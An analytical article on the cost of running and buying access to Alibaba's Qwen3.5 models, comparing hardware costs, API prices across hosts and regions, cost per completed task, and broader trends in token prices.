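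These numbers give a rough check on the idea that prefill explains the 60%. Suppose Qwen3-Max needed the same 16 chips for prefill but 8.6 times as many for decoding. It would then need 85 chips in total, against 24 for Qwen3.5, a saving of 72%. The 8.6 figure is for a context of 32K tokens. The gain is probably smaller at 8K, so an overall saving of about 60% on 8K requests is quite plausible.

Qwen3.5 slows down considerably on long texts. SGLang's documentation recommends settings for an eight-card Huawei Atlas 800I A3 server using four-bit weights. The table shows how many simultaneous requests SGLang's benchmark commands used for two target speeds.

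| Input and output tokens | At 20 tokens per second per user | At 50 tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 / 1,500 | 432 | 160 |
| 16,000 / 1,000 | 144 | 40 |
| 128,000 / 1,000 | 10 | 3 |

When the input grows eightfold, from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, the number of requests the server can handle falls by more than 90%. The Qwen team's figure of 19.0 times at 256K therefore means that long texts took far more computing resources with Qwen3-Max, not that they take few with Qwen3.5. If the requests share 90% of their input, caching lets the server handle 40 long ones at the slower speed instead of 10.

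### Running the model on rented hardware

SemiAnalysis lists three rental rates for a B200, from $1.73 to $2.60 an hour. A company that pays the highest rate and matches SemiAnalysis's throughput at 50 tokens per second per user has a hardware cost of

2.60 ÷ (12,503 × 3,600) × 1,000,000 = $0.058

per million tokens, counting input and output together. A request with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens then costs about $0.0005. For the same request to Qwen3.5-Plus, Alibaba charges about $0.0016 in Beijing and $0.0057 in Singapore, roughly three and eleven times as much.

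The company gets that cost only if it keeps its chips busy. A server with eight B200s costs $499 a day whether it is busy or idle, and at full load it could answer about 940,000 of these requests a day. Running the server becomes cheaper than using Alibaba's service at about 87,000 requests a day (9% of capacity) at the Singapore price, or 303,000 (32%) at the Beijing price. These figures leave out the cost of the engineers who run the server and the spare capacity needed for busy hours.

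The result also depends heavily on tuning. At the throughput Lambda measured, the same server costs $0.51 per million tokens. For this mix of input and output, Alibaba charges an average of $0.62 per million in Singapore and $0.18 in Beijing. The company would have to keep the server busy 81% of the time to beat the Singapore price, and it could not beat the Beijing price even at full use.

Alibaba's own hardware may cost more or less than these rental rates. If Alibaba runs Qwen3.5-Plus about as efficiently as SemiAnalysis ran the downloadable model, even its Beijing price is about three times its hardware cost on such requests. At Lambda's throughput, Alibaba would lose money on each of these requests at the Beijing price.

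## What a finished task costs

A customer can't work out what a finished task costs from the price per token alone. Models differ in how many tokens they use for the same work and in how often they succeed. When a model works as an agent, the customer's software also sends it many requests in the course of one task. The cost of one attempt is the sum of the charges for all these requests, including their thinking tokens. Failed attempts cost money too, so

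cost per solved task = average cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose model A charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and uses 10,000 input and 5,000 output tokens for a task. The attempt costs $0.08. Model B charges one fifth as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, so its attempt costs $0.048. The customer saves 40%, although B's prices are 80% lower. If A solves 80% of the tasks and B solves 60%, a solved task costs $0.10 with A and $0.08 with B, and the saving shrinks to 20%. If B solved fewer than 48% of the tasks, it would cost more per solved task than A.

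Checking the results can add more to the cost of a solved task than the tokens do. If an employee spends a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, a solved task costs $1.35 with A and $1.75 with B. The rates are those of Gemini 3 Pro and of Qwen3.5-Plus in Singapore for short prompts, but the token counts and success rates are invented.

### Qwen3.5 on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis calculates the total cost of running its Intelligence Index on each model. The total was 12% higher for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 3 Pro*, 2025). The newer model used tokens more efficiently, but Google charged more for each one.

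According to Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B generated about 86 million output tokens on the index in February 2026, about 80 million of them thinking tokens. Gemini 3 Pro generated about 56 million and cost about $820. Those two figures follow from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), which gives 57 million tokens and $892 for Google's next version, along with the increases over Gemini 3 Pro.

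Qwen3.5 therefore used 54% more output tokens than Gemini 3 Pro. At $12 per million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's output cost $672, which was most of its total. The table shows what Qwen3.5's 86 million tokens would cost at three of Alibaba's rates. The Beijing rate is for inputs up to 128K tokens, converted at 6.908 yuan to the dollar.

| Alibaba's offer | Output price per million | Cost of 86 million tokens | Share of Gemini 3 Pro's price | Share of Gemini 3 Pro's output bill |
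|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on Alibaba Cloud | $3.60 | $310 | 30% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus in Singapore | $2.40 | $206 | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing | $0.69 | $60 | 5.8% | 8.9% |

For these tests, Alibaba's "one eighteenth" becomes about one eleventh. That is still a large saving, and the two models had similar scores, 45 and 48. The calculation relies on Qwen3.5-Plus generating as many tokens as the downloadable model, which is likely if they are the same network.

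Qwen3.5 also generated 37% more tokens than Qwen3-235B-A22B, which used 63 million. The older model scored 29, so the extra tokens came with much better results. Artificial Analysis gave no token count for Qwen3-Max in that review. If Qwen3.5-Plus needed two and a half times as many tokens as Qwen3-Max for the same work, the two would cost the same despite the 60% difference in price.

### Cost per task on later versions of the index

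Artificial Analysis later began publishing an average cost per task. It calculates this from the prices of input, cached input, thinking and answers, and gives each test the same weight as in the index. It doesn't divide the result by the share of tasks solved. Qwen3.5 cost $0.36 per task on version 4.1.1 of the index and $0.47 on version 4.3.2, which has more work for agents. Alibaba's rates had not changed.

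The next table compares that result with those of two other models. The figures for Qwen3.5 and for Claude Opus 5, which the American company Anthropic released in July 2026, come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. The figures for Google's model come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* and probably belong to the same or a neighbouring version of the index.

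| Model and setting | Input / output price | Output tokens | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, thinking | $0.60 / $3.60 | 95 million | $0.47 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $2 / $12 | 67 million | $1.44 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | $5 / $25 | 26 million | $1.10 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | $5 / $25 | 140 million | $5.86 | 51 |

Anthropic charges more than twice as much per token as Google, yet Claude Opus 5 at low effort cost 24% less per task than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and scored higher. Opus 5's cost per task rose more than fivefold from the lowest effort setting to the highest, although the price per token stayed the same.

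Qwen3.5 was the cheapest per task, but by much less than its token prices suggest. Claude Opus 5 costs about seven times as much per output token and eight times as much per input token. At low effort, it cost only 2.3 times as much per task and scored more than twice as high. The two models cost nearly the same per index point, though this comparison is rough because an index score is not the share of tasks solved. Qwen3.5 would cost $0.31 per task at the Singapore rates of Qwen3.5-Plus, which are a third lower.

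### When thinking pays

Thinking accounts for most of the cost when a model answers a single question. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) examined 151 runs of 27 model configurations on seven tests of mathematics, programming, science, knowledge and following instructions. Thinking made up a median of 94.7% of the cost in runs where it was turned on. At that share, a reply whose input and answer cost one cent costs about 19 cents in total. The study took most of its token counts from Artificial Analysis, so it does not independently confirm that firm's figures.

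Wani and colleagues also measured what customers get for their money. They divided the accuracy gain from thinking, in percentage points, by the ratio of tokens generated with thinking to tokens generated without it. If thinking raises accuracy by ten points and uses five times as many tokens, the score is 2. They treated 1 as the break-even point, but this is a convention, since a correct answer is worth more to some customers than to others.

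Mathematics problems from the 2025 AIME competition had the highest average score. Thinking helped much less on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, because a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 1.233 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, so thinking was only just worthwhile by this measure. More thinking can even reduce accuracy, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 1.7 points lower on the same questions at its maximum setting than at the one below.

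Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.5 at 34 points with thinking and 33 without on version 4.1.1 of its index. On version 4.3.2, it scored the model at 18 with thinking and 21 without. The scores without thinking may be estimates, because the firm marks some scores that way and lists no cost for the model without thinking. Even so, a business that uses Qwen3.5-Plus to sort messages or extract dates has reason to try turning off thinking, which Alibaba Cloud leaves on by default.

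### Cost per task on owned hardware

Wani and colleagues work at Lenovo, which sells servers, and they also compared the price of a task with the cost of running it. They put Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, at 16 bits per parameter, and measured 44,400 tokens per second. Buying, powering and maintaining the server for five years costs $1.013 million in their estimate, or $0.00633 per second. The cost per million tokens is then

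0.00633 ÷ 44,400 × 1,000,000 = $0.142.

Alibaba charges about 25 times the cost of generating output on the server for output from the downloadable model, and about five times that cost for output from Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing. One run of GPQA Diamond cost $4.89 at Alibaba's higher rate and $0.19 on the server, assuming the owner keeps the server busy.

The same server generated 39,000 tokens per second with Qwen3-235B-A22B, so Qwen3.5 was 14% faster. The Qwen team had reported that it was 3.5 times as fast at 32K tokens of context. The questions in these tests are short, so the smaller gain fits the earlier estimate, based on memory traffic, that Qwen3.5's advantage shrinks or disappears with short texts.

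Cost per token on this server was 12% lower for Qwen3.5 than for Qwen3-235B-A22B. But Qwen3.5 used 37% more output tokens on the February index, so at these speeds its output would have cost about 20% more. That may overstate the increase, because the index also includes longer tasks, on which Qwen3.5 has a bigger speed advantage. On short questions, at least, Qwen3.5 gave better answers at roughly the same or a slightly higher serving cost per task.

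### Why agents spend most of the money on input

An agent's bill looks quite different. After each step, the agent's software sends the model the whole history again, including every file and search result so far. If the first request has *a* tokens and each round adds *b*, then *k* rounds use

*ka* + *bk*(*k* − 1)/2

input tokens, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

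Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per round, including 500 that the model writes. After 50 rounds, it has sent 2.7 million input tokens and received 25,000 output tokens. With Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing, the input costs 2.16 yuan and the output 0.12 yuan. After 100 rounds, the input costs 15.89 yuan, more than seven times as much, because there are almost four times as many input tokens and Alibaba charges a higher rate for requests above 128K tokens.

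If the software stores the growing history in Alibaba's explicit cache at each round, the input for 50 rounds costs about 0.31 yuan instead of 2.16.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on every one of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, using the same agent program, OpenHands. These tasks took about 3,500 times as many tokens as single-round reasoning about code and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching.

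On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5. At the Singapore input rate of Qwen3.5-Plus, 1.5 million tokens cost $0.60, or $0.06 if the software reads them all from the explicit cache. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 bugs they all fixed and the 100 none of them fixed, so the difference wasn't simply due to some models attempting harder problems. GPT-5 viewed and changed files less often. About half of the more expensive models' file operations repeated earlier work on the same file.

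The study did not include Qwen3.5. An older Alibaba model for programming, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, was among the more expensive models tested, but Qwen3.5 had different training and may behave differently.

Artificial Analysis's later figures do show that input is a large part of Qwen3.5's cost. Running version 4.3.2 of the index cost $941, of which $342 went to output (95 million tokens at $3.60 per million). The remaining $599, or 64% of the bill, went to input and would pay for about a billion tokens. The firm listed no cache discount for the model. At the Singapore rates for Qwen3.5-Plus, the same run would cost $627 without caching, or about $314 if nine tenths of the input came from the explicit cache.

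### A lower list price and a higher bill

Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, found that a small Qwen3.5 model cost more to use than a competitor with higher prices. They were building a router, a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it correctly. To train and test it, they collected requests that require a model to call a software tool, for example to order shares. They sent each request once to each of eight models and compared most of the resulting calls with the correct ones. The table gives results for six of the models on 9,746 test requests. The last column divides the cost by the share of correct answers.

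| Model | Input / output price | Cost per 1,000 requests | Correct | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $0.29 | 67.8% | $0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $0.05 / $0.15 | $0.35 | 64.9% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2 | $1.28 | 72.3% | $1.77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 / $3 | $1.61 | 36.4% | $4.42 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | $1.75 / $14 | $6.62 | 75.6% | $8.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $11.33 | 74.6% | $15.18 |

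Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest prices of all eight models but cost 23% more per request than GPT-5-nano before rounding. It was also correct less often, so the gap in cost per correct answer was wider. Success rates mattered even more for Kimi K2.5, which cost 26% more per request than GPT-5-mini but 2.5 times as much per correct answer.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute Qwen3.5-9B's higher cost to the number of tokens it used. It generated about 299 output tokens per request, the most of any model, but at $0.15 per million these cost only about $0.045 per 1,000 requests. Qwen3.5-9B cost about $0.06 more than GPT-5-nano for the same number of requests, so it would have cost more even if its output had been free. Both models had the same input price, so the same requests must have produced more billable input for Qwen3.5-9B. Its tokenizer may have split the text into more pieces, or its host may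 have used a longer format for the tool descriptions. Discounts on repeated input could also have lowered GPT-5-nano's bill.

Qwen3.5-9B is a far smaller model than Qwen3.5-Plus, so the comparison says little about how many tokens the larger one would use.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists another small Qwen3.5 model at $0.24 per task with thinking off, and Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.16 on its low setting. Google probably charges more per token, but that depends on which company hosts the Qwen model.

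### The price of a page

Customers usually think in pages or documents, and the price of a page depends on the tokenizer as well as the price per token. If Qwen3.5's larger vocabulary fits 10–60% more text into each token, as the Qwen team's launch figures suggest, a page that used to take 1,000 tokens now takes 625 to 909. The table applies that range to Singapore prices for short requests, on the assumption that the older hosted models used the smaller Qwen3 vocabulary.

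| Qwen3.5-Plus compared with | Price per token | Price per page, 10% gain | Price per page, 60% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, output | −60% | −64% | −75% |
| Qwen-Plus, input | 0% | −9% | −37.5% |
| Qwen-Plus, output with thinking | −40% | −45% | −62.5% |
| Qwen-Plus, output without thinking | +100% | +82% | +25% |

A customer who moved from Qwen-Plus could therefore pay less for input even though Alibaba kept the price per token the same. The saving is probably largest in languages that the old vocabulary covered poorly, and smaller in English and Chinese. For thinking tokens, the saving depends on the language the model reasons in, which may not be the customer's.

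Alibaba's serving cost also falls, because its chips process fewer tokens for the same text. But if Qwen3.5 generates longer reasoning than the older model, the extra tokens can cost customers more than the tokenizer saves them.

### Estimating the cost of a particular workload

The cost of the same task varies a good deal from run to run. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same bug typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off.

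Forecasts of token use are also poor. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models guessed too low. Expert ratings of a bug's difficulty were only weakly related to the number of tokens models used on it.

The ranking of models can change with the type of work. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5-mini ranked fourth of eight models for accuracy on the main set of requests and last on a separate set, while Kimi K2.5 rose from last to fifth. A company that reads insurance claims in Thai has a different mix of input, thinking and answer tokens from any of these tests, and its own standard for a correct result.

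Such a company can run a sample of its own tasks several times on each model, with the caching and thinking settings it would normally use, and record the bill and the number of acceptable results. Running 50 tasks four times each would cost about $62 on Qwen3.5-Plus, at the estimated $0.31 per task in Singapore, and $288 on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at $1.44 per task.

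## What other hosts charge for the open weights

Because Alibaba gave away the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, any company with enough chips can sell access to the model. These hosts did not pay to develop it, and they all sell nearly the same product, so a host that charged far more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper rival. A price that lasts is therefore a rough upper limit on what an efficient host spends to run the model.

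The limit is rough because a host may sell at a loss for a while to attract customers, and its price also has to cover staff, idle chips and profit. Hosts also differ in precision, speed and the longest input they accept, so the same price can buy different levels of service.

### Prices from February to November 2026

Price Per Token's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B API Pricing 2026* (2026) listed five hosts on 27 February, eleven days after the release. AtlasCloud charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $3.50 per million output tokens. Parasail, Together, Novita and Alibaba charged $0.60 and $3.60, which is Alibaba Cloud's list price for the downloadable model in Singapore. Parasail, Together and Novita probably copied Alibaba's price, since three independent companies are unlikely to have had identical costs.

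By April there were nine hosts, and eight of them charged the same price. The table uses figures from DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B API Benchmarks* (2026). The price is an average weighted at three input tokens per output token.

| Host | Price per million tokens | Output tokens per second per user | Seconds to first token | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | $1.25 | 138 | 0.67 | 8-bit |
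| Clarifai | $1.35 | 268 | 0.74 | not disclosed |
| Eigen AI | $1.35 | 136 | 1.66 | not disclosed |
| Together | $1.35 | 101 | 46.50 | not disclosed |
| Novita | $1.35 | 98 | 1.49 | not disclosed |
| Alibaba Cloud | $1.35 | 94 | 2.31 | not disclosed |
| GMI | $1.35 | 78 | 2.40 | 8-bit |
| Nebius | $1.35 | 69 | 1.93 | 4-bit |
| Parasail | $1.35 | 56 | 0.95 | not disclosed |

DeepInfra had an interest in this comparison, in which it ranked first on price and waiting time. But Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 397B A17B (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists the same prices and similar speeds. Clarifai generated text about five times as fast as Parasail at the same price. Higher speed per user normally costs an operator more, so these two hosts would probably have charged different prices if they had based them on their costs.

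Prices have since spread out. By late October, DeepInfra had cut its rates to $0.45 for input and $3.00 for output, reductions of 17% and 12%, according to LLM Reference's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026). SiliconFlow charges $0.39 and $2.34 for an 8-bit version. Alibaba was already selling the model at those prices in early March through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many hosts. OpenRouter's *Qwen* labelled the prices "35% off", and they are exactly 35% below Alibaba's list prices in Singapore.

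OpenRouter's headline price appears to have changed often in the autumn, probably because OpenRouter was showing a different host's price each time. overfeed.news' *Qwen adjusts pricing for three models on OpenRouter* (2026) recorded six changes between 15 October and 27 November, with input between $0.39 and $0.60 and output between $2.34 and $3.60. The site attributed the changes to Qwen, but all five prices in its record match separate offers on OpenRouter's page of 18 November.

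The same page shows which offers customers were using. Cache discounts lower the average input price.

| List price, input / output | Average input price paid | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 / $3.60 | $0.33 | 40.9% |
| $0.45 / $3.00 | $0.28 | 29.6% |
| $0.675 / $4.50, priority service | $0.41 | 18.0% |
| $0.60 / $3.60, three offers | $0.34 to $0.60 | 6.3% |
| $0.55 / $3.50 | $0.55 | 2.5% |
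| $0.39 / $2.34 | $0.39 | 2.1% |
| $0.75 / $4.50 | $0.75 | 0.6% |

The offer with the lowest list price, probably Alibaba's, had only 2.1% of the traffic. It had no cache discount, so its input was not the cheapest for customers who resend long histories. Across all offers, customers paid an average of about $0.34 per million input tokens and $3.56 per million output tokens.

### The gap between Beijing and the other hosts

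Alibaba hosts the downloadable model in Beijing, separately from Qwen3.5-Plus, for 1.2 yuan (about $0.17) per million input tokens and 7.2 yuan (about $1.03) per million output tokens on inputs up to 128K. The prices that overfeed.news recorded for other hosts are 2.3 to 3.5 times as high, but equal to or lower than Alibaba's Singapore price for the same weights. They are 3.4 to 5.2 times the lowest Beijing rate for Qwen3.5-Plus, which is a different product.

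Alibaba charges 50% more for the downloadable model than for Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing, and also in Singapore for inputs up to 256K tokens. The downloadable model has a shorter context window and no caching or batch discount. If the two are the same network, Alibaba may charge less for Qwen3.5-Plus because more users give it fuller batches, or because it wants to steer customers to a service that no competitor can copy exactly.

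### How closely hosts' prices follow their costs

DeepInfra's prices for an older model are good evidence that hosts don't simply add a fixed margin to their costs. It sells two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B, one that answers directly and one that thinks first. Both have the same size and design, so processing a token should cost about the same. TokenCalc's *Qwen/Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507* lists the direct version at $0.09 for input and $0.60 for output. TokenCalc lists the thinking version at $0.30 and $2.90, more than three times as much for input and almost five times as much for output. Longer replies make each output token somewhat more expensive to generate, and a less popular version may leave chips idle, but neither is likely to explain the whole difference.

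DeepInfra's prices do not reflect the claim that Qwen3.5 was 60% cheaper than its predecessor. DeepInfra charges five times as much for Qwen3.5 as for the direct version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, and slightly more for output than for the thinking version, so a customer who switched from either would have paid more per token.

DeepInfra also appears to sell Qwen3.5 itself at three prices. Two other offers on OpenRouter are exactly 50% above and 20% below its standard rates, and their cache prices differ by the same percentages. The more expensive one gives requests priority. The cheaper one, called Flex, was available only 36% of the time. The price difference probably partly reflects costs, because a host can use otherwise idle chips to serve customers who are willing to wait.

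Comparing prices with measured hardware costs is a better way to estimate margins. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B* gives costs for requests with about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, at eight-bit precision and 64 tokens per second per user. A large cloud company that owns its chips would spend $0.195 per million tokens on AMD's MI355X and $0.75 on Nvidia's older H100. The table compares these costs with what customers pay for the same mix of input and output tokens, with Beijing prices converted at 7 yuan to the dollar.

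| Offer | Price per million tokens | Multiple of MI355X cost | Multiple of H100 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Singapore list price, open weights | $2.10 | 10.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepInfra, October | $1.73 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| SiliconFlow | $1.37 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Alibaba in Beijing, open weights | $0.60 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing | $0.40 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Whether a host can profit at Beijing's price depends on its chips. An operator with busy MI355X chips could match that price and keep about half the revenue after paying for hardware, but one using H100s would lose money on every request.

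For coding agents, whose requests mostly repeat earlier text, SemiAnalysis estimates a hardware cost of $0.011 to $0.071 per million tokens, depending on the chip and speed. The hosts on OpenRouter that discount cached input charge at least $0.12 per million tokens for it, so they have room for a margin there too.

These multiples don't mean that hosts make huge profits, because the cost estimates assume busy chips. OpenRouter's page at one point showed 68.7 billion tokens a week for this model, or about 114,000 per second. Nine B200 chips could handle that at the throughput SemiAnalysis measured for 50 tokens per second per user, but eight hosts share the traffic, and each has to keep at least one full copy of the model in memory. A host that gets 2% of the traffic and rents four B200s at $1.73 an hour each would spend about $0.85 per million tokens, 22 times the cost at full load. At SiliconFlow's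 prices, with eight input tokens for each output token, it would earn only $0.61 per million. Hosts have other customers, but low demand for this model could easily use up most of their margin. One host, Doubleword, has already retired the model and recommends a newer and much smaller Qwen model.

### Why Beijing is cheaper

Alibaba has not explained why it charges so much less in Beijing than in Singapore. Electricity, buildings and engineers may cost less in China, but Alibaba's current price list makes it hard to attribute most of the gap to them. The table shows Alibaba Cloud's input prices in yuan per million tokens for short requests in early December 2026.

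| Model | Beijing | Singapore | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.8 | 2.936 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 | 3.747 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2 | 2.998 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12 | 14.988 | 1.2 |
| Qwen4-Max | 10 | 10.938 | 1.1 |

If computing cost 3.7 times as much outside China, Alibaba could break even on Qwen4-Max in Singapore only if at least 70% of the Beijing price were margin. Alibaba might use different chips for different models, but a simpler explanation is that it used to set prices separately for each market and now charges nearly the same everywhere.

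In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), Mingdeng Du, an economist at Wuhan University, found no sign of cheaper computing in China either. When training models, Chinese companies spent on average about 7% more per arithmetic operation than American companies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was small and the data were about training, so this is only weak evidence about the cost of serving customers.

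Customers' willingness to pay explains the Singapore price better. In February, customers outside China would have compared Qwen3.5-Plus with American models that cost several times as much, so Alibaba could charge $0.40 and still look cheap. The other hosts set their prices in this dollar market, with Alibaba's Singapore rate as a reference. Separate prices only work if customers can't easily buy in the cheaper market, but some can get the Beijing price through resellers. 302.ai offers the downloadable model from $0.171 and $1.03, which is exactly Alibaba's Beijing price at 7 yuan to the dollar.

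Higher utilisation may also help Alibaba. For customers with no legal restrictions on location, Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes* recommends the "Global" mode because it draws on a larger pool of computing resources, which makes it easier to fill batches and move work to idle chips. "Global" prices are the same as Beijing's, as one would expect if utilisation were important, but Alibaba may be running those requests in mainland China. Testing this would require figures on how busy Alibaba's chips are in each place, which the company doesn't publish for Qwen3.5-Plus.

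Competition is a plausible reason for the low domestic price. Alibaba launched Qwen3.5 in the same weeks that several Chinese rivals released models, and it had already cut Qwen3-Max's Beijing price by more than half. Du describes an earlier price war, which DeepSeek's V2 model set off across borders in 2024 at $0.14 per million input tokens. However, Qwen3.6-Plus, which followed in April, costs two and a half times as much as Qwen3.5-Plus for short inputs. If rivals had forced Alibaba to charge 0.8 yuan in February, either the pressure must have eased quickly or customers must have been willing to pay more for a better model.

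The *Switchcraft* study lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at $0.60 for input and $3 for output, close to what hosts charged for Qwen3.5 in dollars. That fits the idea that hosts price against similar models, but it doesn't show what Moonshot charged in China. A direct test would compare the yuan prices of ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot in February.

### Whether Alibaba subsidises the price

Alibaba could afford to lose money on Qwen3.5-Plus. In the quarter ending 30 September 2026, its e-commerce group earned an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan before interest, taxes and amortisation, according to *Alibaba's latest results* (Chen Yangyuan, 2026). The division that develops the Qwen models and runs the Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, three times as much as a year earlier. *Cloud profits double, ten billion goes into Qwen* (Rao Fuying, 2026) reported that Alibaba blamed greater investment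 in AI and the Qwen app's rising inference costs. Alibaba is therefore spending more on inference than it earns from at least some of its users. But the app is a consumer product, so its losses don't show that Alibaba sells the API to businesses below cost.

Alibaba's cloud division was profitable, with a margin of 14.5%. Its revenue rose 53% to 61 billion yuan and its adjusted profit rose 121%, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). This is only weak evidence against a subsidy, because the division also sells storage, servers and other services, and a loss on one model would hardly affect the total. Part of its growth also came from training and running models for Alibaba's own AI laboratory. The division can make a profit on that work while the laboratory makes a loss, with no gain to the group as a whole.

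According to Rao, Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu told investors that the cloud division should reach a 20% margin by 2030 and that the company expects to recover its spending on AI computing within three years. Those goals would be hard to reach if Alibaba sold tokens below cost for long. It could still set a low launch price to win customers, who may later move to a more expensive model.

Alibaba's reported results don't separate Qwen3.5-Plus from the rest of its business. An operator with recent chips could cover its hardware costs at the Beijing price, so Alibaba may not need to subsidize the model, but it probably does if it runs the model on chips no more efficient than the H100.

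### The general fall in token prices

Some of Qwen3.5-Plus's low price may be part of a wider trend. Du compiled 62 prices that companies charged for well-known models between 2020 and 2026 and combined them with OpenRouter's prices for 318 models on 28 March 2026 and a database of training costs. Du divided the models into three price tiers and fitted a curve to the historical input prices in each:

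P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt),

where P₀ is the fitted starting price, t the number of years since the first observation in the tier, and λ the rate of decline. The price halves every 0.693 ÷ λ years.

| Tier, by input price per million tokens | Observations | Time for the price to halve | Variation explained by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle, $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
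| Flagship, over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Du compares these rates with Moore's law, under which the price of computing halves about every two years. Prices in the two cheaper tiers fell faster than that. The curve hardly fits flagship prices, because companies kept introducing expensive new reasoning models.

The paper also gives a much larger figure, a 600-fold fall from GPT-3's $60 in 2020 to the $0.10 that Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, which would mean the price halved every six months. This figure compares one of the most expensive early models with one of the cheapest later ones, so it exaggerates the usual decline, although the newer model was also far better.

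At the middle tier's rate, prices fall by about 17% in five months. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Plus five months after Qwen3-Max, at an input price in Singapore 67% lower. Compared with Qwen-Plus, however, the input price for short requests had not fallen, so whether Alibaba was ahead of the trend depends on which model is treated as the predecessor.

The fitted curves are too imprecise to predict the price of a single model. The economy curve gives about $0.26 for February 2026, more than twice Qwen3.5-Plus's input price in Beijing and two thirds of its input price in Singapore. At $0.60, the downloadable model belongs to the middle tier, whose curve gives about $4.70. Sorting models by price also distorts the result, because a model that becomes cheap enough moves to another tier. Du also treats GPT-4 inconsistently, as an example of a flagship and as the start of the middle tier's decline.

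Du argues that from May 2024, competition drove prices down more than technology did. The evidence is a statistical test for a break in the price trend (p = 0.005). But Du ran the test at many possible dates and chose the strongest result, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The test also can't distinguish lower margins from lower costs, because it uses only price data.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), a later automated study of 358 models on OpenRouter in November, found that models listed more recently were neither measurably cheaper nor more expensive than older ones. The two studies can both be right, because Du used historical prices, including those of expensive models that companies have since withdrawn, while the later study used current prices and covered only models still on sale. Neither study fully adjusts its price trend for quality,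 so customers may be getting much better models for the same money.

In the November study, open-weight models had a median price of $0.35 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for each output token. At the same ratio, Qwen3.5 is cheap by comparison in Beijing, where Qwen3.5-Plus costs $0.26, but fairly expensive almost everywhere else. Qwen3.5-Plus costs $0.90 in Singapore, and the most used offer of the downloadable model on OpenRouter costs $1.28.
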